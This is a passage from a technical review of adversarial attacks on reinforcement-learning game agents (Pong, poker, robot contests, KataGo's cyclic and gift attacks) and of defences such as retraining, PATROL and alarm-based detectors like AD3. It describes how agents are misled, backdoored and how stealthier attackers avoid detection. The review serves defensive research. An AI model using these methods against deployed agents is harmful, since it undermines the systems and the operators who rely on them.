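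The controller usually kept its rewards high when attacks came in periods of 10,000 steps, but it sometimes chose the wrong policy and corrected itself only after a run of poor rewards. When the periods were shorter than 250 steps, its choices became more stable but its typical reward fell. It seems to have stopped distinguishing between the two conditions and trained both policies for a mixture of them.

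In Pong, 250 steps take about 17 seconds, so an attacker who switched the alteration on and off within each rally would be well below that limit. A Pong agent also receives a reward only when someone scores, whereas the agent in the square world learns after every step whether it has moved closer to the goal. If the attack also distorts the Pong agent's estimates of value, the first clear sign of trouble may be a lost point. Lee and colleagues warn that rewards would fall further in tasks where one wrong action has serious consequences.

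The second policy also takes far too long to learn during a game. Training the controller under attack took 450 rounds of up to 1,000 steps, which would be more than eight hours of Pong. A defender would need to have the second policy ready before the match.

A policy that someone else trained independently could also help against a backdoor. When an opponent triggers the backdoor with a legal move, the agent's observation is accurate, so cleaning it would not help, and a predicted observation would contain the same trigger. Switching to a network without the backdoor removes the fault, provided the defender has such a network and detects the problem in time.

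### Recovery after the attack stops

An attack does little lasting damage to an agent that no longer learns. Within a few decisions of the attack ending, the agent's four-frame memory contains only clean frames, and it plays as well as before. However, it can't get back the points it lost, and winning from behind may be difficult.

If the agent keeps learning while it plays, the attack can damage the policy itself. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, define resilience as the ability to recover from an attack and robustness as the ability to keep working during one. They trained DQN agents on Pong and Breakout to near their best performance, then altered some of the frames with FGSM at ε = 0.004 while training continued.

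When Behzadan and Munir altered 20% or 40% of frames, performance fell almost steadily to a low point and then began to recover, although the attack never stopped. At 80% and 100%, the agents didn't recover within the experiment. The researchers suggest that a DQN agent can adapt only after the store of past experience it learns from contains enough altered frames to represent the attack. This would explain why performance fell before recovering, but not why agents that saw more altered frames failed to recover.

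When tested without an attack, the agents trained with 20% or 40% of frames altered played almost as well as the original agent, while those trained with 80% or 100% altered did much worse. A heavy attack can therefore do lasting damage to an agent that learns from it. An operator can prevent this by switching off learning when an alarm sounds, or undo it by restoring a saved copy of the network.

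Recovery from sparse attacks took many games of further training, so it wouldn't save an agent in the match where the attack began, though it might help over a long season. Behzadan and Munir found that agents trained under attack were more robust than the original when every frame was altered, which suggests that the training carried over to heavier attacks of the same kind. This result is more hopeful than those of later experiments on adversarial training, in which Pong agents still lost every point under a stronger attack.

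### When the right move is no longer available

All these methods assume the agent can still make the correct move once it knows what that is. *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) studies an attacker who takes moves away. In poker, for example, the agent might be unable to raise with a strong hand. The attacker needs control over the game's software or the agent's controls, and learns which move to take away in each situation.

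Most of the experiments use small poker games. Kuhn poker has three cards and two actions. Leduc poker has six cards, three actions and two rounds of betting, and Kujur built larger versions with up to 40 cards. In the largest, a DQN agent's average result fell from −0.09 to −3.00 chips a hand when the attacker chose which moves to remove, and to −0.63 when moves were removed at random. The targeted attack still worked in ordinary Leduc when the attacker couldn't see the agent's private card.

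Kujur reports that the agents didn't recover even with three times as much training under attack. In a ten-card version of Leduc, agents that averaged −0.06 before the attack fell to about −1.9. Over another 15,000 hands with the same moves missing, their results fluctuated between −1.2 and −2.1 without improving. These agents used neural fictitious self-play, which combines the best response to an opponent with an average of the agent's own past strategies.

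More training under attack could even make the result worse, as this comparison in ordinary Leduc shows:

| When the attacker removes moves | Average result per hand |
|---|---|
| Never | +0.05 |
| Only after training has finished | −0.58 |
| During further training and in the test | −2.65 |
| From the start of training and in the test | −2.71 |

A likely reason is that the opponent learns too. The agents train against themselves, but only one side loses moves, so the other side gets thousands of hands to practise exploiting the weakness. In Kuhn poker, the loss was 0.98 against an opponent that kept learning and 0.84 against a fixed one. However, the loss against the fixed opponent varied too much between runs for the difference to be reliable.

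The failure to recover is less surprising in Kuhn poker than in Leduc. Kuhn poker has only two actions, so removing one leaves the agent with no choice, and training can't help. In Leduc, the agent usually still has two actions, but the best remaining strategy may still lose. Kujur doesn't calculate how well a perfect player would do with the same moves missing, so it's unclear how much of the loss better learning could have recovered.

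The size of the effect is also uncertain. For the same learning method in ordinary Leduc, the reported average result under attack ranges from −2.30 to −3.50 across experiments, and one run ended at only −0.40. Training with randomly missing actions reduced the average loss from 2.45 to 1.82, but the error ranges overlap.

Agents can adapt to a missing move when another route is available. In a chase on a five-by-five grid, an agent that could never move up found a way around and scored 0.71, about the same as the 0.70 it scored with all its moves. When the attacker removed whichever move mattered most in each position, the score fell to −0.58. Better predictions or cleaner pictures wouldn't help in that case, and someone would have to restore the missing moves from outside the agent. Kujur left the removals in place until the end of each experiment, so it remains unknown how quickly an agent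 trained without a move would start using it again.

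## Defending against opponents who manipulate through legal moves

Cleaning or predicting frames doesn't help against an adversarial policy such as the fallen blocker, because the runner's observations are already accurate. A defense has to change how the agent responds to strange but real positions.

Adversarial policies can beat both simulated robots and Pong agents. *PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2021 attack in which the opponent learns to push the victim away from its usual actions. In simulated two-player Pong, this attack succeeded much more often than the original method of training adversarial policies.

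### Hiding the opponent

Gleave and colleagues took their victims from a public collection of simulated robots, which had practised against older versions of their opponents for at least 680 million steps. The adversaries trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many. They won by finding postures that misled one particular victim, and merely behaving oddly was not enough. Opponents that stood limp or moved at random won less than 1% of games in the blocking and sumo contests. (They did better as goalkeepers in a penalty shoot-out, where they won up to half the games, presumably because the kicker often missed.)

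To hide the blocker, Gleave and colleagues replaced its position in the runner's input with a fixed, typical starting position. The same change that rescued the runner from the adversary made it much worse against a normal blocker:

| What the runner receives | Runner's wins against a normal blocker | Runner's wins against the adversarial blocker |
|---|---|---|
| The blocker's true position | 53% | 14% |
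| A fixed position | 22% | 99% |

The runner learned to use the blocker's position in ways that work against normal blockers, and the adversary exploits this dependence. An ideal reasoner would never do worse on average for having more information, because it could ignore whatever didn't help, but the runner can't. Hiding the opponent in every game would also take away information that helps against normal blockers, so it would be a poor defence unless most opponents were adversarial.

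It also doesn't apply to every game. A Go program can't ignore its opponent's stones, and a Pong agent that couldn't see the other paddle would lose useful information but still have to deal with the ball the paddle returned.

Gleave and colleagues suspected that an agent is easier to mislead when the opponent controls more of its input. In sumo between humanoid robots, the opponent's joint positions make up 24 of the victim's inputs, compared with 15 in sumo between four-legged robots, and the adversaries did much better against the humanoids. But a four-legged robot is also harder to knock off balance, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of inputs.

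The rules can also limit the attacker. A humanoid wrestler loses if it falls, so the adversary couldn't lie down and learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, less than the best normal opponents did.

### Retraining against a known adversary

The obvious remedy is to train the victim against the opponent that beat it. Gleave and colleagues tried this in the blocking contest, and the adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. However, a runner trained only against the adversary lost its skill against a normal blocker. When training alternated randomly between the two kinds of blocker, the runner kept most of its skill, though the normal blocker won 57% of games, up from 48%.

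Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against both retrained runners. These won at least as often as the first adversary had, and they also beat the original runner. The first adversary had made the runner fall without touching it, while the new ones lay on the ground and tripped it. Although retraining didn't make the runner win, it may therefore have removed some of the runner's confusion and forced the attacker to rely on physical contact, which is closer to what a blocker is supposed to do.

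A victim's resilience may depend on which opponents it is retrained against. In *Imitating Opponent to Win*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022) trained adversaries with the help of a second network that learned to imitate the victim. They report that retraining a victim against these adversaries also made it substantially more resilient to adversaries trained with other algorithms. That is better than protection against one known opponent, but a defender also needs to know how the retrained victim performs when an attacker trains a new adversary against it.

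### The cyclic attack in Go

These robots were fairly weak players, so their failures might have come from a general lack of skill. Go programs are a better test because they are far stronger than any human. They also seem easy to defend, since the opponent can only place stones on legal points and avoiding blunders has no downside for the program.

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. Strong players constantly judge whether a group is alive, meaning the opponent can't capture it if its owner answers correctly.

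In the cyclic attack, the adversary places a small group where the victim is likely to surround it with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring. The victim could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which has few liberties and no way to escape, but it treats the ring as safe and plays elsewhere. The adversary eventually fills the ring's last liberty and captures the whole ring, which usually decides the game.

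An adversary won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time, by using a new trick. The adversary otherwise plays so badly that amateurs beat it, and an amateur who knows the trick can avoid it almost every time.

KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, then searches the most promising moves further. Researchers measure this search in visits per move, and KataGo plays at a superhuman level from about 64 visits. The adversary won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and still won 72% at ten million.

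*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences against this attack by training new adversaries against each defended program, which is a much stricter test than replaying the old attack. The attacker could query the victim's network on any position but couldn't read its parameters. That is less access than the attacks in the Pong test bed needed, but more than an ordinary opponent has.

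They also measured the computing used to train each adversary as a share of that used to train the victim. An attacker who used as much as the victim could train an equally good player and win half its games, so an adversary that wins often with far less computing is evidence of a particular weakness.

### Practice from constructed positions

KataGo's developer, David Wu, introduced the first defence himself. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's practice games against itself began from hand-written positions that contained the cyclic pattern. The share started at 0.08% and grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found more examples. KataGo learned to beat the original adversary, but not the ones trained afterwards:

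| KataGo version | Adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins | Adversary's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023, after 5 months of this training | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023, after a year | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023, after a year | Cyclic, with a nearly fixed shape inside the ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023, after a year | The same | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
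| May 2024, after 1.4 years | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024, after 1.4 years | The same | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

In the gift attack, which involves no ring, KataGo needlessly offers two stones, which a human would not do. It apparently expects to take one back, but the rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier position. One of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though it trained under the rule against repetition and its network receives a marker for every move the rule forbids.

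In February 2024, Wu added positions from two of the new adversaries to KataGo's training. By May, the gift adversary, which had been winning 91% of its games, won none of 200, and the cyclic adversary's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%. KataGo also learned to counter these attacks faster than it had learned to counter the first one. But Tseng and colleagues then trained the May 2023 adversary further against the new KataGo, and it produced the larger ring in the last two rows of the table.

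The 9% in those rows includes all the earlier training that the adversary built on. An attacker who already had the older adversary would need only the additional training, which took 293 days of computing on a single V100 graphics processor. That is about 0.7% of the roughly 41,500 days needed to train KataGo.

The newest version of KataGo that the adversaries attacked dates from May 2024. The KataGo project began releasing larger, stronger networks that same month, and the adversaries may win at different rates against those.

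### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues next tried to find the attacks before an opponent could. They trained KataGo against the original adversary, trained a new adversary against that version of KataGo, and repeated the process for nine rounds. In each defensive round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, to keep its general skill.

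At 256 visits, each version of KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the adversary it trained with, and it also held up against earlier adversaries. But Tseng and colleagues report that the ninth adversary, which no version had trained against, won 90% of games against the final version. This adversary used 26% as much computing as the victim. The 90% presumably comes from games with less search, because the same adversary won 59% at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

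The ninth adversary had an advantage that a real attacker probably wouldn't have, because it was developed from the eight the defender had used privately. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more without access to those adversaries or to the intermediate versions of KataGo. One left many of its own stones open to capture while building a long, complicated ring. Using only 5% as much computing as the victim, it won 81% of games at 512 visits but just 4% at 4,096 visits, where further training had stopped helping. The other won 91% at 512 visits and also failed at high visit counts.

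Repeated retraining therefore gave substantial protection against an outsider, provided that KataGo searched enough. It failed when the attacker could build on the defender's own work, so a defender who uses this method should keep the practice adversaries secret. Even then, two failed attempts don't prove that another outsider would fail.

The defence also made KataGo weaker in ordinary play. The 2022 version that Tseng and colleagues started from won 66% of games against the final version when both used 4,096 visits. In a tournament where most opponents play normally, this loss of strength could lead to more losses than the cyclic attack does.

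Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took about 5,100 processor-days, while training KataGo to resist them took only 282. This gives the defender a large advantage against any known attack. But the defender has to cover every variant, because the attacker needs only one that works. To humans, the ring attacks all look like the same trick, so a person who learns to beat one can beat nearly all of them, whereas KataGo seems to learn each variant separately.

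Tseng and colleagues suggest finding attacks with less compute, so that KataGo can practise against many more, and making KataGo learn more from each one. The first approach would also help real attackers, so the second looks safer, but the researchers did not find a training method that achieves it.

### A different kind of network

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Its developer suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for deciding whether a group is alive, and that this rule fails for large rings. A transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly, so it might avoid the problem.

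Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that uses a vision transformer. They judged it about as strong as the best humans at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. They then trained an adversary against it, which won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again with a cyclic attack.

Including the training it inherited, this adversary took more than four times as much compute to train as the transformer. The additional training alone used about 73% as much compute as the transformer's training. The original adversary provides better evidence of a shared weakness. It loses to amateurs and had never trained against a transformer, but it still won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits.

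So convolution isn't the cause, or at least not the only one, though a much deeper transformer might do better. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play training. A program that plays only against an equally strong copy of itself has little incentive to explore positions that neither side would normally create. This explanation also fits the gift attack, but they haven't tested it by training an equally strong program in some other way.

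### Policies with a guaranteed worst case

Repeatedly retraining an agent against new attacks can go in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose an agent always plays rock. The attacker learns to play paper, the agent retrains and plays scissors, the attacker switches to rock, and the agent moves on to paper. Each time, the agent learns to beat the attacker's current strategy but would lose every game to the next one. The Go experiment didn't cycle, since later versions could still beat earlier adversaries. But Guo and colleagues show that alternating retraining can fail to converge even in simple games.

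An agent that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability breaks the cycle, because no opponent can do better than even against it on average. If both players do this, neither can gain by changing, which makes the pair a Nash equilibrium. In any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium pair of policies π₁\* and π₂\* satisfies

V(π₁, π₂\*) ≤ V(π₁\*, π₂\*) ≤ V(π₁\*, π₂)

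Here V is the first player's expected return, and π₁ and π₂ are any other policies. The right-hand side means no opponent, adversarial or not, can push the first player's return below its equilibrium value. The left-hand side means no other policy gives the first player a better guarantee.

PATROL is a training method that searches for such a pair directly. It is designed for a defender who doesn't know the attack in advance and can't interfere with the attacker's training. The defender may retrain the agent after it has lost many games, but this protects it only in later games.

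Guo and colleagues prove that PATROL converges asymptotically to an equilibrium, meaning that it gets as close as desired with enough training. They also report that agents trained with it resisted adversarial policies much better than agents trained through self-play in robot contests and StarCraft II. However, the proof doesn't establish how close a particular network is when training stops, and Go programs show that large weaknesses can remain even after very long training.

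Even a perfect equilibrium policy guarantees only the value of the game, which may be low. In Pong with identical paddles, the value is an even chance of winning. In the blocking contest, if a perfect blocker could always stop the runner, even the best runner would have no guaranteed chance of winning. An equilibrium policy may also win less often against weak opponents than a policy designed to exploit their mistakes.

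Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, give a guarantee for a finite amount of training. In their model, the attacker may have only partial control of the opponent. At each step the opponent follows the attacker's policy with probability κ and its normal policy otherwise, so κ = 1 is an ordinary adversarial policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, they prove that

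largest loss of value ≤ 2κ/(1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is 20,000κ, while the largest possible value is 100. The bound is therefore informative only if the attacker controls fewer than one step in 200.

Their defence lets the attacker learn much faster than the victim. When both learn at the same speed, they can keep adjusting to each other without settling. If the attacker has almost finished adapting before the victim takes its next small step, the victim always trains against something close to its most damaging opponent. In one version, the attacker finds its best response completely before each of the victim's steps. In another, which needs less computation, the attacker has a much higher learning rate.

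Liu and colleagues prove that, averaged over the training run, the victim's worst-case result comes within δ of the best that any policy could achieve. For the version with complete best responses, the number of steps grows in proportion to 1/δ², so halving δ takes four times as many steps. The version that needs less computation requires extremely small learning rates. Halving δ means dividing the attacker's rate by 16 and the victim's by 256.

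The proof relies on two assumptions that make it hard to apply to a game like Go:

- The policy is a table with a separate entry for every action in every state, and the training time grows with the number of states. Go has roughly 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, and its programs use neural networks instead of tables.
- A quantity called the mismatch coefficient must be finite. It compares how often the players reach each state with how often the game starts there. Every normal game of Go starts from an empty board, so the coefficient is infinite as soon as anyone plays a stone.

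A trainer could get around the second problem by starting practice games from many positions, much as Wu did with KataGo. The guarantee would then cover only average results over those positions, so it would not ensure safety in a normal game.

The experiments are encouraging but on a smaller scale. A computer can search all of Kuhn poker, a three-card game, and calculate the worst case exactly. In that game, the method with complete best responses was the most robust and stable, and the version that needs less computation came close when the attacker learned fast enough. In a robot sumo contest, new attackers did worse against victims trained with this second version than against victims trained through self-play or at a single speed. Liu and colleagues could only test the sumo victims against attackers they had trained, so a better attacker might still exist.

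### When a third party joins the game

The equilibrium argument covers two players with opposite interests. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng et al., 2025) studies an attacker who belongs to neither side. In StarCraft II, the attacker controls neutral units that seem to be bystanders but move in ways that disrupt the victim. In a driving simulator, the attacker controls other cars.

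Peng and colleagues tested PATROL on a StarCraft II map where an undefended agent won every game without the attack and 4% with it. With PATROL, the agent won 82% of games under attack. When they retrained the attackers and changed their number, its win rate fell to 38%. The agent still won 98% of games without an attack, so the defence hardly harmed its normal play.

This is consistent with the proof behind PATROL, whose assumptions exclude contests with bystanders. But a certificate for two-player games gives no assurance about an agent in a game with more participants. Peng and colleagues changed the attackers' training and their number at the same time, so it's unclear how much each contributed to the fall.

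They also tried two simpler defences. CAMP hardly helped in StarCraft II, where the agent won 6% of games under attack, as one would expect, because CAMP is designed for corrupted observations and these were accurate. Retraining against fixed attackers on a harder map raised the victim's win rate under attack from zero to 80%, but its win rate without an attack fell from 95% to 35%. Like the retrained runner, the agent seems to have become worse at the normal game by learning to play one unusual version of it.

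Peng and colleagues claim that no existing work can detect or defend against their attack. Their experiments support a narrower conclusion, because none of the three defences they tested was a detector.

### Training against many opponents

League training is meant to avoid the narrowness of self-play by keeping a varied population of opponents. The league used to train AlphaStar, a 2019 StarCraft II program, included agents trained only to find weaknesses in the others. A related method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), repeatedly works out how best to mix its existing policies, trains a new policy to beat that mixture, and adds that policy to the population.

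After their retraining experiment, Gleave and colleagues recommended something similar, in which new agents continually join and each trains against a fixed opponent for a long time. Tseng and colleagues think PSRO might discover the cyclic attack without help and train agents to resist it. They also mention DeepNash, which approximates an equilibrium in the board game Stratego, as a possibility, but they didn't test either method in Go. Their nine rounds resembled a very small league in which each adversary descended from the one before, which may be why all nine used the same basic trick.

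To compare such methods, researchers use exploitability, the gap between the value of the game and what a policy earns against its worst opponent:

exploitability of π = v − min over opponents π′ of V(π, π′)

In rock-paper-scissors, if a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, an agent that always plays rock has an exploitability of 1, because the value of the game, v, is 0 and the agent's worst result is −1. (Liu and colleagues leave out v, which changes the number but not the ranking of policies.) In a large game, nobody can be certain of finding the opponent that does best against an agent. Training an adversary therefore gives only a lower bound on exploitability, and a low measured figure may mean that the search for an adversary wasn't good enough.

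Exploitability can also fail to capture what is strange about these defeats, because it can rate losing to a strong player as worse than losing to a trick that an amateur could refute. If two Go players alternate colours and a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the value of the game is 0.5. The ninth adversary won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits, so it doesn't establish any exploitability at that setting. At 4,096 visits it won 59%, which establishes an exploitability of at least 0.09, but the ordinary 2022 version of KataGo won 66%, which establishes at least 0.16.

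Tseng and colleagues therefore add a standard that they call human robustness. Suppose an observer who knows everything about a game can choose when a person of ordinary skill takes over the program's decisions. If that person, without hindsight, would reliably turn defeats into wins, the program isn't human-robust. None of the three defended Go programs met this standard, and people with expert knowledge could carry out several of the attacks themselves.

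### Responding during the game

The same standard suggests a way to recover, which is to have a person play a few moves whenever the program is about to blunder. Go is slow enough for this, if the rules allow it. But the standard assumes an observer who already knows when to step in, and a real defender would need a detector to identify those moments.

Gleave and colleagues found a possible sign of manipulation in the victim's network. They fitted a statistical model to the network's internal activity during games against a normal opponent. Activity during games against the adversary was the least likely under this model, but activity against an opponent moving at random was almost as unlikely. In humanoid sumo, so was activity against two normal opponents that the model hadn't been fitted to. A detector built on this signal might well raise an alarm whenever the agent met a new opponent.

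Attackers can also become harder to notice. In one of Liu and colleagues' sumo comparisons, an attacker with partial control (κ = 0.2) won as often as one with full control while changing the distribution of positions much less. *PolicyGuard* scores the agent's own behaviour and detected backdoors that opponents triggered through their actions. However, an adversarial policy can work without a backdoor, and the mistakes it causes may be subtler.

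An uncertain alarm can still be useful if the response to it costs little. In the blocking contest, the agent could respond by ignoring its opponent's position. If p is the probability that the blocker is adversarial, the winning rates in the table above favour hiding it when

0.99p + 0.22(1 − p) > 0.14p + 0.53(1 − p)

This is true when p is above about 0.27, so the runner should switch even if the alarm is more likely false than true. The calculation assumes the switch comes early enough and the attacker hasn't prepared for it. An attacker who expected it could try tripping the runner, which doesn't depend on the runner seeing the attacker.

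A Go program could respond by searching more. Against the outsider's complicated ring, going from 512 to 4,096 visits per move cut the adversary's win rate from 81% to 4%, but took eight times the computing. Against the ninth adversary, a further sixteenfold increase lowered the win rate only from 59% to 42%. When Tseng and colleagues gave a defended program more visits, it needed fewer to pull ahead of a copy of itself limited to 512 visits than to pull ahead of the strongest adversaries.

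Halting play is harder to justify when an opponent manipulates the agent through legal moves than when someone tampers with its input, because the opponent has broken no rule. If the rules allow a pause, the agent could use it to search further.

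## How large a lead makes a defence too late

More search, a cleaner observation or a sound second policy can help only while good moves can still change the result. A recoverable position is one from which the defended agent can still avoid losing with a stated probability, such as 90%. The definition needs a number because many games have no clear last moment when a defence can still work. The agent's chances shrink with each mistake, and the operator has to decide how small a chance is worth playing for.

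### What perfect play can still guarantee

Let W(s, π, π′) be the probability that the agent avoids losing from position s when it follows policy π and the opponent follows π′. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the value of a position is the best chance the agent can guarantee from there:

v(s) = max over π of min over π′ of W(s, π, π′)

Recovery changes only the agent's future moves, so it can't guarantee more than v(s). Suppose an attack causes a blunder that lowers v from 0.9 to 0.2. A defence that restored perfect play on the next move would still guarantee only a 20% chance of avoiding a loss.

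The agent can do better than this guarantee if its opponent plays badly. Between two perfect Pong players with identical paddles, a player who trails 0–20 has to win 21 points in a row at even odds, which happens about once in two million games. But the DQN agent that Tekgul and Marchal trained beat the computer 21–0 in every game without an attack, so it won the 21 straight points that such a comeback requires. If a defence completely restored this agent's normal play, the agent could still win from 0–20 down.

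That conclusion relies on ten perfect games. Even if the games were independent, the agent's true chance of a perfect game could still be as low as 74% (the 95% confidence limit). Tekgul and Marchal note that Atari episodes differ little from one another, so the ten games may amount to fewer than ten independent tests.

*Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a noisier version of Pong in which, a quarter of the time, the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of the one it chose. Going 21 points without a miss would be much harder in this version, even for an agent with a perfect view of the game.

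### The race to 21

After most recoveries, an agent still wins only some of the remaining points, which limits how large a lead it is likely to overcome. Suppose the agent needs n more points to win, the opponent needs m, and the agent wins each point independently with probability p.

If the agent wins the game, it wins the last point. Before that point, it has won n − 1 and the opponent has won some number k, which is at most m − 1. These earlier points can come in any order, so there are C(n − 1 + k, k) possible sequences, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Each sequence, including the last point, has probability pⁿ(1 − p)ᵏ. Adding up the possible values of k gives the agent's chance of winning:

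P(win) = Σ C(n − 1 + k, k) pⁿ (1 − p)ᵏ, for k from 0 to m − 1

At 19–19, for example, each side needs two more points to win. The agent can win the next two, with probability p², or split the next two and win the third, with probability 2p²(1 − p). If p is 0.6, its chance of winning is 0.36 + 0.288, or about 65%.

The table gives the chance of winning from several scores in a game where the agent has yet to score.

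| Score | p = 0.5 | p = 0.75 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0 | 50% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0–5 | 20% | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0–10 | 3.5% | 87% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0–13 | 0.6% | 60% | 99.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 0–15 | 0.1% | 34% | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| 0–18 | Under 0.01% | 5% | 59% | 99.8% |
| 0–20 | Under 0.0001% | 0.2% | 11% | 81% |

A defence that only makes the agent as good as its opponent is too late almost as soon as the opponent gets ahead. One that restores the agent to winning 90% of points can wait until 0–15 with little risk. At 0–20, the agent must win 21 points in a row, so the formula reduces to p²¹, and even an agent that wins 99% of points loses about one game in five.

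Visual Foresight, which replaces a suspicious frame with a predicted one, is a real example of a defence that only partly restores an agent's play. Under the UAP-S attack at ε = 0.02, the defended agent's average return in Pong was 9.4, equivalent to a score of about 21 to 11.6, or 64% of the points. At that rate, the agent wins about 97% of games if the defence works from the first rally, but only about one in six if it starts working when the agent is behind 0–13.

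Averages over different attacks can be misleading. Suppose a defence restores perfect play against half of all attacks and leaves the agent evenly matched with its opponent against the other half. The agent wins 75% of points on average, so the table would give it a 0.2% chance of winning from 0–20 and a 60% chance from 0–13. The true chance is about 50% from either score, because the agent wins every point against half of the attacks and almost never catches up against the rest. Visual Foresight behaves a little like this, with full recovery under FGSM and practically none under OSFW. A defender who wants to know whether a position is recoverable therefore needs a separate estimate of p for each kind of attack.

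The points may not be independent either. An agent that misses a ball at a certain angle will probably miss the next ball at that angle too, especially in a game as predictable as Atari Pong. This repetition makes both perfect comebacks and complete failures more common than the formula implies.

### The score when AD3 raises its alarm

AD3, the detector that compares an agent's action sequence with its habits, can't raise an alarm in Pong before about step 580. Tekgul and Marchal don't report the score at the time of the alarm or the length of the attacked games, so the score has to be estimated.

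A one-sided game of Pong is short. According to *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), a full game has between 21 and 41 rounds, so a 0–21 defeat has the fewest possible. An attacked agent also tends to miss early in the rally. But AD3 raised its alarm before the end of every attacked game, so none of those games can have ended before step 580. For a 0–21 defeat, that is an average of at least 27 steps per point.

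Step counts from other experiments may not be directly comparable, because they depend on how many frames each step covers. Tekgul and Marchal use four frames per step. In *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*, the number varies randomly between two and four, so the same game would take about a third more steps.

The next table assumes that the opponent scores at a steady rate and the agent doesn't score. The last two columns apply the race formula to a defence that starts working when the alarm goes off.

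| Assumed length of a 0–21 game | Time per point | Estimated score at step 580 | Chance of winning, p = 0.75 | Chance of winning, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 steps | 1.9 seconds | 0–20 | 0.2% | 11% |
| 800 steps | 2.5 seconds | 0–15 | 34% | 96% |
| 900 steps | 2.9 seconds | 0–13 | 60% | 99.5% |
| 1,200 steps | 3.8 seconds | 0–10 | 87% | Over 99.9% |

Nearly three seconds per point seems a reasonable guess, since that includes any pause before the serve, the flight of the ball and any shots the agent returns before it misses. At that rate, the agent trails by about 0–13 at the earliest alarm. This is only an estimate, and a difference of one second per point would change the score by several points.

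The same calculation can show how soon an alarm must come. If games last 900 steps and the target is to win 90% of them, an agent that wins three-quarters of its points after recovery can't be further behind than 0–9. The alarm must therefore come before the tenth point, at about step 429, when AD3 has barely begun its comparisons. The alarm can come as late as about step 728 if the agent wins 90% of its points, or about step 856 if it wins 99%. AD3 is therefore fast enough for an excellent recovery method but too slow for a mediocre one. A detector that reacted within half a second would leave the agent no further behind than 0–1, and even the mediocre method would then win nearly every game.

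An attack that starts after the agent has built a lead takes longer to detect, but the agent keeps the points it has already won. In the earlier two-action example, AD3 took about 690 steps to respond to an attack that began after 1,000 clean steps. At the same scoring rate, the opponent wins 16 points in that time. If the agent was leading 12–0 when the attack began, the score is 12–16 when AD3 raises the alarm. With p at 0.75, the agent still wins 79% of games from there, compared with 60% from 0–13.

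### Games that one mistake decides

Pong gives a defence unusually long to respond because a single error concedes at most one point in a game played to 21, whereas other games end much more abruptly.

| Game | What makes the result final | Time available under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The opponent's 21st point | At least 580 steps in AD3's tests |
| Breakout | The agent's last missed ball | Sometimes only 112 steps |
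| Two-player games with a triggered backdoor | Often a single fall | Usually about 60 to 70 steps |
| Go | A large capture, or a move well before it | Until the last move that can save the group |

In a wrestling match between humanoid robots, the agent loses when it falls. The score is level until one side loses, so it can't be used as a warning. Once an opponent triggers a backdoor, a defence usually has only about 60 to 70 steps to detect the fault and correct the agent's balance. AD3's 400-step opening in Pong would last longer than several whole wrestling matches.

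A fall may also become unavoidable before the robot touches the ground, once it has tipped too far for any movement of its joints to keep it upright. In such games v(s) can drop from nearly one to zero in a few steps, and a defender gains more from responding those few steps sooner than from improving the recovery.

Breakout has no opponent, so an attack doesn't build a lead. It ends the game early and prevents the agent from scoring more. Tekgul and Marchal set r to 0.6 for the DQN agent, so an alarm probably needs 24 abnormal steps after the 60-step opening, which means it can't come before step 84. In the shortest attacked games, this leaves 28 steps, or just under two seconds. Halting then doesn't protect any points, because continuing to play can't take away those already scored. Only recovery can add to the score in the time left.

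### When a Go program notices that it is losing

A Go program can also fail to recognise that its opponent is ahead. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website that accompanies the research, the victim of the cyclic attack has many chances to save its ring of stones but does not detect the danger. It still predicts a win with high confidence many moves after the loss has become irreversible.

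A simplified capturing race shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose the small group inside the ring has three liberties and the ring has five, ignoring any they share, and the victim is to move. The victim needs three moves to capture the inside group, while the adversary needs five to capture the ring. The victim can therefore play elsewhere twice and still win the race.

If the victim plays elsewhere a third time, the ring has two liberties left on the victim's next turn. The victim fills one of the inside group's liberties, the adversary fills one of the ring's, the victim fills another of the inside group's, and the adversary captures the ring. The victim lost the game by playing elsewhere the third time, but every stone of the ring was still on the board then, so nothing would lead a program that rates large rings as safe to lower its estimate.

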